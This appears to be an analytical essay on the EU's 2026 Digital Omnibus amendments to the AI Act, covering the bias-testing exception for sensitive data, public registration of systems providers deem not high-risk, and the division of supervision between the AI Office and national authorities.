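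There are two good replies. First, condition (a) determines whether an organisation may use sensitive data at all, but the words "to the extent strictly necessary" also limit how much it may use, about how many people and for how long. Second, when legislators delete a word from a rule, a court may well conclude that they meant to relax it. The authorities therefore had reason to want "strictly" back, although the practical difference between the two tests was probably smaller than the attention it received.

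The change would also have had little effect on the police. The European Commission confirmed that law enforcement authorities could rely on Article 4a, but the EU directive on data protection in policing already lets them use sensitive data only where strictly necessary.

*AI omnibus* (2026), a February position paper from the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, instead criticises the requirement that an organisation meet every condition on the list, whatever the circumstances. Under the GDPR, an organisation normally assesses the risks of what it is doing, chooses suitable safeguards and answers for its choice. A fixed list can be too strict for a small, low-risk test. The association's most concrete example is condition (e), the duty to delete the data once the organisation has corrected the bias. Other laws may require a company to keep records for audits or reports to regulators, and without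 the data it may struggle to show that its system still complies.

This problem is real but limited. Condition (e) covers only the sensitive data themselves, so the company can keep its results, its method and the anonymous totals. It only loses the ability to repeat the test on the same data.

DIGITALEUROPE proposed two alternatives. The legislators could delete Article 4a and deal with the matter only in the GDPR, through amendments in the wider Digital Omnibus, or they could keep the article in the AI Act but replace the list with more flexible wording modelled on the GDPR. The first option would have been risky for the association's own members. The wider Digital Omnibus is still under negotiation, so companies would have had no EU-wide exception for bias tests in the meantime.

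The Commission also never estimated the value of Article 4a. It calculated savings for only four other measures.

### The case for a narrower text

Civil society groups were still not satisfied after Parliament and the Council agreed to restore the strict test, and they published their main criticisms in June 2026.

EDF (2026), a briefing by the European Disability Forum, points out that the permission to use sensitive data reaches much further than the duty to look for bias, which falls mainly on providers of high-risk systems. Employers, public authorities and companies can decide for themselves whether there may be a bias problem, whether they need sensitive data to investigate it, and how much. The briefing says a ban on reusing the data is "not enough if no one checks" whether organisations obey it. It adds that industry pushed for the change, not civil society or human rights bodies.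 The staff document partly supports this. It describes the extension as a frequent request in the Commission's consultation, where business associations and companies sent in more than 60% of the responses and NGOs 9.4%. The request it describes was for data to train and test AI systems in general, and the Commission narrowed this to bias.

However, correcting bias is not always clearly different from ordinary product development, and the EDF's best point concerns such cases. A speech recognition system may understand most people well but fail with people whose disability affects their speech. The obvious correction is to train it on more recordings of them. The company would then be collecting health-related data on a disadvantaged group while improving a product it sells. The people concerned might welcome a system that understands them, but they would have supplied valuable data without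 being able to refuse or ask for payment. The EDF calls this "unpaid data extraction".

The forum goes a little too far when it suggests that the public interest in finding bias can outweigh a person's right to refuse. Article 4a lifts the ban on using sensitive data without consent, but it does not require anyone to answer a question about their health or ethnicity, and the GDPR's right to object often still applies. But these rights are of little use to people who do not know that a company is using data it already holds about them.

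The forum would prefer stronger duties for developers and users of AI systems. It also wants less use of sensitive data, and the two demands are harder to combine than it acknowledges, because a company that must test for bias against disabled people needs to know who is disabled. The company could meet both demands by recruiting paid volunteers, but they may not be representative.

When testing for bias is allowed but not required, the employers most likely to find a gap between ethnic groups have the least reason to test, because a rejected applicant could use the result as evidence in court. Companies also have more reason to claim that they are correcting bias if they can profit from the data.

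The digital rights network EDRi and eight other organisations wanted Parliament to reject the whole law. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) warns that using sensitive data in AI development will become normal instead of exceptional. The EDF reports that two European networks of equality and human rights bodies had given a similar warning about large-scale collection. More than 80 children's rights, family and mental health organisations and experts had asked the legislators to exclude children's data from Article 4a, but the adopted article does not exclude it.

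EDRi also doubts that pseudonymisation, part of condition (b), still protects people, since advanced AI tools can easily re-identify them. It sees an "oversight gap" for systems that are not high-risk, because most of the AI Act's requirements do not apply to them. The gap is only partly real, since data protection authorities can investigate such a system and condition (f) requires the organisation to record its reasons. But Article 4a does not require an organisation to tell a regulator when it starts a test, so an authority may hear of it only after a complaint or a leak.

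### What the legislators adopted

The European Parliament and Council did what the EDPB and EDPS had asked on strict necessity, so the test applies in both paragraphs and to every organisation. They also added the kinds of bias to paragraph 2 and clarified the word "may".

The request for examples had less effect. Recital 9 contains only one, which is tools that score applications for public permits or licences, where bias can restrict people's rights or keep certain groups from using public services. It is a good example because the harm is easy to see and the tools can fall outside the high-risk list. But the authorities had asked for examples of systems "or models", and the recital has none of an AI model on its own. A company that trains a general-purpose language model does not know every way its customers will use it, so the company will find it especially hard to judge which biases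 are likely to harm someone.

The words "sufficiently serious" do not appear. Paragraph 2 instead covers "possible biases that are likely to" affect health and safety, have a negative impact on fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Does this wording have the same effect?

The adopted wording only partly limits the exception to serious harms. It excludes far-fetched harms and those unrelated to safety, rights or equality, but it sets no minimum severity. The word "likely" concerns only how probable an effect is, and a bias can be almost certain to have a trivial effect. Any "negative impact" on a fundamental right is enough, and the EU Charter protects many rights, including freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. The bias also need only be "possible". This makes sense, since an organisation tests to find out whether a bias exists, but it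 also means that the organisation needs no evidence of one before it starts.

Other wording may partly fill the gap. Organisations may use the data only "exceptionally", and recital 9 ties the permission to a substantial public interest, which a trivial bias hardly affects. The GDPR also requires any law that relies on this exception to be proportionate to its aim. A court could therefore read a minimum level of seriousness into Article 4a. The Commission's draft would have made this easier in one respect, because paragraph 2 included the word "proportionate", and proportionality is the usual test in EU law for whether a benefit justifies the harm. The legislators dropped that word when they restored "strictly". A data protection authority that wants to stop a pointless test now has to develop this argument itself, whereas the wording that the EDPB and EDPS had proposed would have provided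 one.

### Three cases

Suppose a city uses an AI system to score applications for permits to run a food stall, and officials look more closely at applications with a poor score. The city wants to know whether the system gives worse scores to applicants from an ethnic minority. This case is close to the example in recital 9. A refusal can leave someone without a livelihood, and EU law prohibits ethnic discrimination in access to self-employment, so the test would probably meet even the authorities' stricter threshold.

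The city must still show that it needs the data. If the national statistics office can link the applications to its own records and return anonymous totals, condition (a) points to that solution. If not, the city must decide how many people to include, and here the formula for the margin of error is useful in reverse. To measure an approval rate p to within a margin m, the city needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m²

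people from the minority. If the system approves about 70% of them, a margin of 10 percentage points requires 81 people and a margin of 5 points requires 323. So the amount of data that is strictly necessary depends on how small a gap the city wants to be able to detect. A city that only wants to rule out a very large gap would find it hard to justify collecting the ethnicity of 323 applicants. One that has good reason to look for a smaller gap could justify it, and might need every minority applicant it has.

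The supermarket chain uses a high-risk hiring tool that it bought rather than developed, so the chain falls under paragraph 2. Hiring is one of the clearest cases of likely discrimination, and there would be little dispute about the kind of bias involved.

Strict necessity is harder to show. Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's guide to the proposal, gives the example of testing whether a screening model ranks CVs differently depending on names or other features that suggest a person's race. The chain can run much of that test without any real person's data, by comparing the scores of invented CVs that differ only in the name. Since condition (a) favours synthetic data wherever they are effective, the chain should normally start with them. But invented CVs would not reveal every bias. If the program marks down postcodes where many real applicants from a minority live,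 only a comparison of real applicants would show how much this affects the group. The chain could then argue that it needs data on their ethnicity.

Correcting a bias would be harder for the chain than detecting it, because only the provider can retrain the program and condition (d) forbids the chain to pass on the sensitive data. The chain can send the provider anonymous totals, change its own settings or stop using the program. The provider may then have to repeat the test with its own data, so two organisations would collect sensitive data to deal with one bias.

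A music streaming service might suspect that its recommendations suit some ethnic groups less well than others. Under the authorities' wording, it probably could not collect listeners' ethnicity to check, because poor music recommendations are not serious enough to justify collecting that data.

The answer is less certain under the adopted wording. EU law also prohibits ethnic discrimination in services that are available to the public, and the company could argue that a bias is giving some customers a worse service. Paragraph 2 also mentions systems whose "outputs influence inputs for future operations", and recommenders fit that description. When the service recommends a song, more people play it, which makes the system more likely to recommend it again, so a small bias can grow. A data protection authority could reply that the permission is exceptional and that the service can ask its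 users whether they like their recommendations without asking about their ethnicity. That reply seems stronger, but it depends on how a court reads "exceptionally" and "strictly necessary".

A test might be justified even under the authorities' threshold if the company is worried about harm to musicians rather than listeners. A recommender that steers people away from artists of a certain origin can reduce those artists' income, which is a more serious harm.

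### The separate exception for AI development

The Commission proposed a second exception at the same time, in the wider Digital Omnibus, that is easy to confuse with the first. This exception, a new point (k) in Article 9(2) of the GDPR, would cover sensitive data that remain in the material a company uses to develop or operate an AI system.

The European Commission told national officials that the two provisions do not overlap. Under Article 4a, an organisation uses sensitive data because its test requires it. Point (k) would cover sensitive data that the organisation does not need. For example, a developer that trains a language model on text from the internet will pick up forum posts in which people describe their illnesses. The developer does not need this health information, but finding and removing every instance may be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Point (k) would allow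 the remaining sensitive data under certain conditions.

DIGITALEUROPE wanted point (k) to explicitly include bias detection and correction. The provision, meant for data that nobody needs, would then also have covered data that a company deliberately collects, without applying the six conditions of Article 4a. EDRi objects to the combined effect of the two exceptions even as the Commission drafted them. One lets organisations bring in sensitive data to test for bias and the other lets them leave such data in place, so sensitive data could become a normal part of AI development.

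In their second joint opinion, on the wider Digital Omnibus in February 2026, the two data protection authorities also opposed a change to the GDPR's definition of personal data that Wiewiórowski said "would significantly narrow the concept". White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that under the Commission's text, data would not necessarily have counted as personal even if someone could use them to identify an individual. This also matters for Article 4a, because an organisation needs an exception from the GDPR's ban only if it is handling personal data. If pseudonymised records had fallen outside the definition for companies that could not identify the people in them, those companies could have used the records to test for bias, or for much else, without meeting any of the six conditions.

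The member states rejected the new definition when they agreed their position in the Council on 21 October 2026. They kept the idea of allowing sensitive data in AI training but added new safeguards, as White reports. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and Parliament does not expect to settle its own until February 2027. Negotiations between the two institutions can start after that. Until they reach an agreement, organisations can use only one of the two exceptions, Article 4a.

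## Public registration of systems that providers consider not high-risk

The provider of an exempted system may now test it for bias but does not have to, and most of the AI Act's other duties do not apply either. The exemption depends on the provider having correctly judged that the system is not high-risk, and no regulator has to confirm that judgement before the system goes on sale. Instead, Article 49(2) requires the provider to register the system in a public EU database. The Commission planned to abolish this duty. The legislators kept it but dropped two of the nine items on the registration form, including the provider's explanation of why the system is exempt.

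### How a provider exempts its own system

A system with one of the uses in Annex III is high-risk unless Article 6(3) exempts it. The general test, in the European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of the provision, is whether the system poses a significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. One way to pass is by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption applies if the provider intends the system for at least one of four kinds of task:

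- (a) a narrow procedural task;
- (b) improving the result of something a person has already done, such as polishing the wording of a reference that a teacher has written;
- (c) detecting patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it (a program might flag that a teacher marked one class more harshly than usual);
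- (d) preparing for an assessment in an Annex III area, for example by translating applicants' certificates.

Article 6(3) does not make clear how its general test and its list of conditions fit together. On a literal reading, meeting one condition is enough, but a system can do preparatory work and still sway the decision. Suppose a program condenses each job application to three lines and the recruiter reads nothing else. The provider could cite condition (d), which covers preparatory tasks, and a critic could reply that the summaries materially influence who gets an interview. The text supports both positions.

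A system in an Annex III area is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if one of the listed exemptions would otherwise apply. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work.

A provider that thinks its system is not high-risk assesses this itself. Under Article 6(4), it must document the assessment before selling the system or putting it into service, show the documentation to national authorities on request, and register the system.

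### A tool that sorts job applications

Suppose a software company develops a tool that sorts job applications into folders. Recruitment is an Annex III area, and the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system. The company therefore needs the exemption to avoid the high-risk rules.

In the simplest version, the tool reads the vacancy number on each application and moves the file to the folder for that vacancy. This looks like a narrow procedural task. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 give classifying documents into predefined categories as an example. The tool does not evaluate anyone, so the profiling rule does not apply. The company writes this down, registers the tool and can start selling it.

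Suppose the company changes the folders to "less than five years' experience" and "five years or more". The tool still sorts documents into predefined categories, but it now extracts a fact about each applicant that matters for the job, and a busy recruiter may never open the first folder. Two competent lawyers could disagree about whether this is still a procedural task and whether it is already profiling. If the folders are "promising" and "less promising", there is little room for disagreement, because the tool is evaluating people.

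The company could truthfully describe all three versions as a tool that "sorts job applications into folders". An outsider can't judge whether the exemption is justified without knowing what the tool sorts by.

The tool's classification can also depend on whether it is sold as part of a larger system. Freshfields reports that the draft guidelines leave a component outside the high-risk category only if it is genuinely separable, does strictly procedural or preparatory work and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. A company that built the vacancy sorter into a larger program for ranking applicants would find it harder to show that the sorter meets these conditions.

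### What the Commission wanted to delete

The Commission proposed to remove the registration duty from Article 6(4) and to delete Article 49(2) and Section B of Annex VIII, which lists the information a provider must enter. Providers would still have had to document their assessments and show them to national authorities on request.

The Commission argued that the burden of registering exempted systems is not justified because they do not pose a significant risk. Some respondents to its consultation had complained about that burden. The argument depends on the provider's assessment being correct, which the register is meant to let others check. It would still be reasonable if providers were nearly always right, because many companies with harmless systems would then have to register so that others could catch a few careless ones. But nobody knows how often providers will be wrong, since the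 high-risk rules for Annex III systems do not apply yet.

The burden itself is small. The EDPB and EDPS cited the Commission's own estimate that deletion would benefit at most 1,485 companies, which would save EUR 100 each, or EUR 148,500 a year in total. They called these savings "negligible". The Commission reached the figure in three steps:

- Of the 1.65 million companies in the EU with ten or more employees, 13.5% use AI, which makes 222,750.
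- It assumed that a third of these also develop AI, that 10% of those have systems in high-risk areas and that at most 20% of those could claim the exemption: 222,750 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1,485.
- Registration should take no more than 2.5 hours on average, at EUR 40 an hour: 1,485 × 2.5 × 40 = EUR 148,500.

The share of companies using AI comes from a survey of companies in general. The other percentages are assumptions, and some choices probably make the result too low. The calculation leaves out companies with fewer than ten employees, although many AI developers are very small, and it counts 2.5 hours per company whether the company has one exempted system or twenty. On the other hand, it treats the saving as annual, even though a provider does much of the work only once.

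None of this changes the conclusion much. If the true figure were ten times higher, it would be about EUR 1.5 million a year, or half a percent of the lowest estimate for the whole proposal's savings (EUR 297.2 million). Fairly small benefits from registration would also outweigh the original estimate of EUR 148,500. For example, if five people each lost a year's work at EUR 30,000 because of a badly designed hiring tool, their combined loss would be EUR 150,000.

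The estimate does leave out the risk to a provider's reputation, which companies may care about more than 2.5 hours of paperwork. Competitors, journalists and regulators can see from a public entry that the provider has claimed an exemption, and customers may worry about a system listed in a database for high-risk systems even when it is harmless. A cautious company might also pay a lawyer to check what it publishes. The EDPB and EDPS saw the reputational risk as a point in favour of registration, because it gives providers a reason to be careful.

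### The authorities' case for the register

The EDPB and EDPS reasoned that an exempted system could still pose significant risks, because its provider may have judged wrongly. They considered public registration a proportionate condition for letting companies classify their own products, and expected it to help three groups.

The public could see why a provider considers its system not high-risk. A rejected applicant or a trade union, for example, could read what the folder tool does and challenge its classification. But this argument does not work for systems used by the police or border authorities, because Article 49(4) puts them in a section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see.

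Companies could check the provider's reasoning before buying a system and consider it when they manage the risks of using the system. If the supermarket chain buys a tool that its provider has wrongly exempted, the chain may be using a high-risk system without the human oversight and other precautions that the Act requires of deployers. A large chain could make the provider disclose its assessment as a condition of the sale, but a small employer that buys a standard subscription online probably could not, so the register would be more useful to the small employer.

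National authorities, including fundamental rights bodies, would learn about a system before it reached the market. They could then ask for the documentation and take action where necessary. Under Article 80 of the AI Act, a market surveillance authority that has sufficient reason to think a provider has wrongly exempted a system must evaluate it, and can order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. A provider that misclassified the system to evade those rules can be fined.

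The EDPB and EDPS warned of the risk of incorrect assessments and pointed to "existing differing interpretations" of the exemption. As evidence, they cited two pages of a 2025 report by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence*, in a footnote, without figures or examples. The citation supports the claim that people read Article 6(3) in different ways, but it doesn't show how many systems providers would classify wrongly. The folder tool is a small example of the same problem, since a slight change in the labels is enough to turn an easy case into a doubtful one.

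### Would a register deter anyone?

The authorities also argued that deleting the registration requirement would create an "undesirable incentive" for providers to claim the exemption unduly and "without critical analysis". This prediction about providers' behaviour is less certain than the claim that a register informs people.

Consider first a provider that knows its system is high-risk and is thinking of exempting it anyway. It gains from doing so if

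S > p × L,

where S is what it saves by avoiding the high-risk rules, p is the probability that someone discovers the false claim, and L is what the provider then loses through fines, late compliance and lost customers. If S is EUR 100,000 and L is EUR 1 million (both figures are invented), the false claim pays unless the chance of discovery is above 10%.

A register affects this calculation only if it raises p, which requires someone to read it. Authorities with few staff may not. The AI Act lets them use the database when they check for wrong exemptions, but it sets no minimum number of checks. Others also have reasons to look, such as a competitor that has paid for full compliance and resents a rival that has not. Campaigners and journalists might search for a particular kind of system. So the chance of discovery would probably rise a little even without systematic checks, though perhaps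 not to 10%.

A dishonest provider could also fail to register, but it would risk being noticed. When exempted systems must be registered, a recruitment system covered by Annex III should appear in the database as either high-risk or exempt, so a buyer who can't find it has a reason to ask questions. If exempted systems didn't have to be registered, a missing entry would not suggest a breach, because the provider might have exempted its system lawfully.

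The words "without critical analysis" suggest that the authorities were worried at least as much about careless providers as about dishonest ones. Careless providers don't weigh the chance of being caught, but having to name one of the four conditions in a public form might prompt them to read Article 6(3) properly, even if nobody checks the entry. This is plausible, but the duty to document the assessment should have much the same effect, and the proposal left that duty in place.

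The prediction that deleting the registration requirement would encourage providers to exempt systems wrongly is therefore only moderately convincing. But the register would be useful even if it deterred nobody, because authorities could use it to choose which systems to inspect.

### Is documentation on request enough?

The Commission's approach relied on the documentation that authorities can request, which has the clear advantage of being more detailed than a public entry. A full assessment can describe a system's data, intended users and limits, whereas the registration form has room for only a few lines. An inspector checking whether a particular exemption is justified would rather have the assessment.

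An inspector has to know that a system exists before asking for its documentation. EDRi and its allies argued in June 2026 that without registration, even enforcement authorities "would not necessarily have known which providers had exempted themselves", and there would have been "no meaningful public trace". This problem is more serious for some systems than for others. An authority can find a recruitment tool that a company advertises online, but it would have more trouble finding a program that a public office developed for its own use in preparing benefits decisions, and might hear of it only after a complaint.

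Under Article 6(4), only authorities can request the provider's assessment, so buyers, researchers and rejected applicants have no right to see it. A public entry made before the sale also records what the provider claimed at the time, which makes it harder to produce a more convenient justification later.

The EDPB and EDPS concluded that the internal assessment was not sufficient without registration. An authority can use the register to see which systems to ask about, and the documented assessment to judge the provider's answer.

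### What the legislators kept and what they cut

The European Parliament and Council left Articles 6(3), 6(4) and 49(2) unchanged, so providers must still register exempted systems. In recital 22 of the amending Regulation, the legislators described registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". To make it simpler and more proportionate, they deleted points 7 and 9 of Annex VIII, Section B.

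The table lists all nine points, with what the provider of the folder tool might have entered. The points that the legislators kept are in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the two that they deleted.

| Point | Information | Possible entry for the folder tool | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider's name, address and contact details | A software company in Ghent | Required |
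| 2 | The same details for anyone who submits the form on the provider's behalf | None | Required |
| 3 | The same details for the authorised representative, where applicable | None | Required |
| 4 | Trade name and any other reference that identifies the system | "FolderSort 2" | Required |
| 5 | Intended purpose | Sorts job applications into folders | Required |
| 6 | Condition or conditions under Article 6(3) | (a), narrow procedural task | Required |
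| 7 | Short summary of the grounds for considering the system not high-risk | Reads only the vacancy number and does not assess applicants | Deleted |
| 8 | Status (on the market or in service, withdrawn, recalled) | On the market | Required |
| 9 | Member states where the system is on the market, in service or available | Belgium, France, Netherlands | Deleted |

Providers must keep the remaining information up to date. The longer form for high-risk systems has thirteen points, including a short description of the data a system uses and how it works, and it still requires a list of member states.

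The EDPB and EDPS had asked the legislators to maintain the duty to register, and the legislators did. But the two bodies' argument about the public depended on the provider's grounds for considering a system not high-risk. Their description of the existing duty specifically cited points 6 and 7 of Section B. The legislators kept point 6, which gives the legal category, and deleted point 7, which gives the explanation.

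The provider of the folder tool could now submit the same entry whether the tool sorts by vacancy number or by years of experience. Under the old form, it would have had to explain why sorting by experience was harmless, leave out an awkward fact, or write something too vague to be useful. An experienced reader could have noticed any of these.

### Is the shorter entry good enough?

EDRi and its allies welcomed the survival of the register but regarded the shorter form as a step backwards. They considered Article 6(3) already a great success for industry lobbyists, because it lets companies decide for themselves whether they fall under the strictest rules. They argued that this discretion requires real transparency, and that regulators, researchers and affected people will find it harder to check whether companies have classified their systems correctly. Without the list of member states,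 human rights groups will also struggle to track a system across countries.

The EDPB and EDPS are right that the provider's reasons disappear from the public entry, but point 6 still shows which condition the provider relies on. Together with the intended purpose, this is enough to expose an obvious mistake, such as a provider claiming that a tool that "ranks applicants by suitability" performs a narrow procedural task. The entry is least informative in borderline cases, such as a tool that sorts applications into folders by years of experience, where an explanation would have been most useful.

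The legislators disagreed. According to recital 22, the shorter form strikes a better balance without undermining protection, since exempted systems do not pose a significant risk and providers must still document their assessment. The first reason repeats the Commission's assumption that the provider is right. The second is stronger, because an authority that learns of a system from the register can request the full assessment, which is more useful than a short summary. Losing point 7 is therefore mostly an inconvenience for authorities, who must write to the provider before they can tell a strong case for exemption from a weak one. Members of the public cannot request the assessment, so they lose access to the provider's explanation.

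The deletion probably doesn't save much work. The provider already has its reasons in writing, so point 7 required only a summary of an existing document. If leaving out the summary saves half an hour, the saving on the Commission's assumptions is EUR 20 per company, or EUR 29,700 a year across the EU. Companies may value the confidentiality more than the time saved. A published explanation could reveal how a product works, and a rival or a rejected applicant could use it against the provider.

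The case for deleting the list of member states is stronger. Providers had to keep it current, and software that anyone can subscribe to online may be available in all 27. The list would have been more informative for systems that a provider installs for particular customers, such as a program for schools in two countries. Without the list, an authority in Portugal can no longer search the register for the exempted systems available there, and has to ask providers or look for other signs. The legislators kept the same item for high-risk systems, so they evidently did not think it impractical in general.

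### The guidelines and the database

Better guidance could prevent some of the mistakes that the EDPB and EDPS feared. Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, with a comprehensive list of examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The Commission missed the deadline. The guidelines were not available when the EDPB and EDPS adopted their opinion in January, or when Parliament and the Council reached their political agreement on 7 May.

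The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) followed on 19 May. The three documents deal with general principles, Annex I and Annex III. Their examples are meant to cover all areas, but the Commission does not regard them as exhaustive and may update them. According to a disclaimer in the first document, the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the text is open to comments before the Commission adopts a final version. The Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a guidance page for companies, still refers to the "draft Guidelines".

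Secure Privacy (2026), a company blog on compliance, calls the draft the reference text for every classification decision companies make before the high-risk rules apply. It warns companies to re-examine any system they have exempted on the grounds that it only ranks, filters or prepares material for a person to decide on. A compliance company has an interest in worrying its readers, but the warning fits Article 6(3), because a tool that ranks people will often be profiling them.

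Even the final guidelines will not settle every dispute. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, although national market surveillance authorities are expected to follow them. The guidelines should reduce honest mistakes, but they can do little about providers that describe their systems misleadingly. They will also make the register easier to use, since readers can compare a system's stated purpose with the Commission's examples.

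The register is untested, and it is unclear whether it is open to providers yet. The date on which registration becomes compulsory is also slightly unclear. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general date of application and 2 December 2027 as the date for the high-risk rules on Annex III systems. The legislators set the later date by postponing Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Those sections include Article 6, which contains the exemption, but not Article 49, which contains the duty to register and is in Section 5. Read alone, Article 49 has therefore applied since August 2026. But a provider does not need an exemption until Annex III systems count as high-risk, so the more sensible reading is that registration becomes compulsory in December 2027.

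The entries could later also help the Commission decide whether to change the four conditions in Article 6(3). It can add or modify conditions, and must delete any of them if necessary to maintain the level of protection, but in each case it needs "concrete and reliable evidence". Because point 6 was kept, the Commission will be able to count how many providers rely on each condition and for what kinds of system, but someone will have to read the providers' assessments to find out whether they were right to do so.

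## Who supervises AI systems and who protects personal data in them

Which authority supervises an AI system depends on who developed it, who uses it and which law applies. The Commission proposed changes to the AI Office's powers, to requests for documents by fundamental rights bodies, and to regulatory sandboxes. The EDPB and EDPS saw advantages in all three, but wanted national authorities to be able to act when the AI Office did not, and data protection authorities to keep their powers and independence.

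### Why one system can have several supervisors

Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, describes the AI Act as a product safety law that also reflects a concern for individual rights, whereas the GDPR protects fundamental rights directly. A market surveillance authority mainly checks whether a provider has built, tested and documented a system properly. A data protection authority checks whether an organisation uses people's data lawfully and keeps it safe. The supermarket chain's ranking program could satisfy one authority and not the other, for instance if it is accurate and well documented but the chain keeps rejected applicants' CVs for ten years without a good reason.

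When two laws cover the same activity, the later and more specific one normally prevails. Wünschelbaum, in *Without Prejudice to What?*, explains that Article 2(7) of the AI Act rules this out by leaving the GDPR unaffected, as similar clauses do in other EU digital laws. But these clauses do not specify how both laws can apply to the same data, which is the decisive question in practice. Wünschelbaum proposes weighing the requirements of the newer laws within the GDPR's own tests. For example, whether a company has a "legitimate" interest in using data depends partly on what other laws require of it. The legislators changed little in Article 2(7), mainly replacing the reference to Article 10(5) with one to Article 4a, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

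A single body can enforce both laws, as some member states have chosen, but it must be independent. Article 8(3) of the Charter requires independent oversight of personal data, and the Court of Justice interprets this kind of requirement strictly. In *Commission v Germany* (2010), it held that Germany had broken EU law by letting state governments scrutinise the authorities that supervised companies' use of personal data. The mere risk of political influence was enough to establish the breach. The Court reasoned that a government might want access to the data for tax or police purposes, or might favour companies that matter to the local economy.

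A similar objection applies to the Commission. Under Article 3(47) of the AI Act, every reference to the AI Office is a reference to the Commission, which promotes the European AI industry and uses AI systems itself. The Commission can still enforce product rules, just as it enforces competition law. The AI Office can therefore take over the work of market surveillance authorities, but not that of data protection authorities.

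### When only the AI Office can act

The AI Office already had the power to supervise an AI system built on a general-purpose model if the same provider had developed both. The Commission proposed to make the Office "exclusively competent" for such systems, except those related to products covered by Annex I. It also proposed giving the Office sole charge of AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

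The EDPB and EDPS acknowledged that there are good reasons to centralise this work. If a chatbot gives dangerous answers, the fault may lie in the underlying model, which the AI Office already supervises. A national authority would see only part of the problem, and 27 authorities might reach different conclusions about the same product.

The EDPB and EDPS worried that making the AI Office "exclusively" competent might prevent a national authority from opening a case when the Office had not acted or did not want to. The proposal required authorities to cooperate actively, but the EDPB and EDPS doubted that this would be enough. They also wanted the AI Office to coordinate closely with data protection authorities when a system threatened privacy, and they wanted the law to specify which types of general-purpose model would give the Office sole competence.

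The GDPR also concentrates power in cross-border cases, but with more checks. The authority in the country where a company has its main establishment usually leads the case. The other authorities concerned can object to its draft decision, and the EDPB settles disputes they cannot resolve. In an emergency, another authority can take temporary measures in its own territory. The Commission's proposal had no equivalent for systems under the AI Office.

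The legislators kept the AI Office's exclusive competence but gave national authorities a right to a reply from it. Under Article 75(2a), a market surveillance authority with "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect an infringement can ask the AI Office to assess the matter. The authority sends the request through its country's single point of contact, names the company and sets out the facts and the provisions concerned. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request. Within four months, it must either say that it intends to use its powers or give reasons for not doing so. If it acts, it must also report on major developments and the outcome.

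This makes it harder for the AI Office to ignore a problem, since a written refusal would look bad if people later came to harm. But a national authority that receives a refusal still cannot open its own case against the provider. The deadline also applies only to deciding whether to act, not to finishing an investigation.

Article 75a(2) restates the right to make a request with a lower threshold, under which an authority needs only a "reason to suspect" non-compliance. The provision mentions no deadline, so an authority with weak evidence could rely on it but might struggle to insist on an answer within four months.

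Neither provision gives this right to a data protection authority unless it is also a market surveillance authority. The AI Office must, "where appropriate", consult the authorities involved in applying the AI Act. These may include data protection authorities, but Article 75 does not name them. The legislators did not adopt the specific duty of coordination that the EDPB and EDPS requested. A data protection authority can try to persuade its national market surveillance authority to write to the AI Office. The Office can also act on its own initiative or after a complaint.

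### Which systems the exclusive competence covers

In the adopted Article 75(1), the European Parliament and Council clarified who must have developed the model and the system and excluded certain uses, rather than listing types of model.

The Office is now also responsible where two companies in the same undertaking, which in practice usually means the same corporate group, develop the model and the system. Under the Commission's wording, a group that had developed its model in one subsidiary and its chatbot in another could have argued that a national authority was in charge. The legislators closed this gap. They also excluded four kinds of system from the rule on general-purpose models:

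- systems related to products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices;
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply;
- systems that law enforcement authorities, border management authorities or financial institutions provide, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)";
- systems for the administration of justice, such as a program that helps judges research the law.

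The third exception is awkwardly worded, because Article 74(6) concerns only financial institutions. The condition presumably applies only to them, since otherwise the exception would never cover the police or border authorities.

Even on that reading, the exception has little effect on policing, because it covers systems that a police force provides and few forces develop a general-purpose model. If a force buys a system that a large AI developer built on its own model, the AI Office supervises the developer. The national authority supervises only the force's use of the system, because the Office's exclusive competence covers deployers only when they are also the provider or belong to the same undertaking.

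For high-risk systems in policing and migration, Article 74(8) requires the market surveillance authority to be a data protection authority or a body with comparable independence. The AI Office's exclusive competence appears to remove that guarantee for large developers that sell such systems, but not for the police forces that buy them. The EDPB and EDPS did not mention this, although it illustrates their concern about independence better than most of the examples they gave.

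It is also still unclear which companies count as the developer of a model. Suppose the Ghent software company that sells the folder tool builds a new product on another company's openly available language model. The Belgian authority supervises the product. If the company retrains the model extensively, however, it may become the provider of a new model, and supervision would move to the AI Office. The request for a clearer definition is still relevant because an authority might have to investigate the retraining before it knew whether it was responsible for the case.

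In the cases that fall to it, the AI Office can inspect business premises, order a company to explain its system and make a company's promises legally binding. It can also impose fines and periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. It must notify the national authority before it bans or restricts a system on that country's market. The legislators added that the Office must receive adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the money is not guaranteed.

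Under recital 32, oversight of very large platforms starts with the risk assessments and audits that the DSA already requires. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. But officials need the company's agreement to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other, which could make it harder to combine two investigations of the same service.

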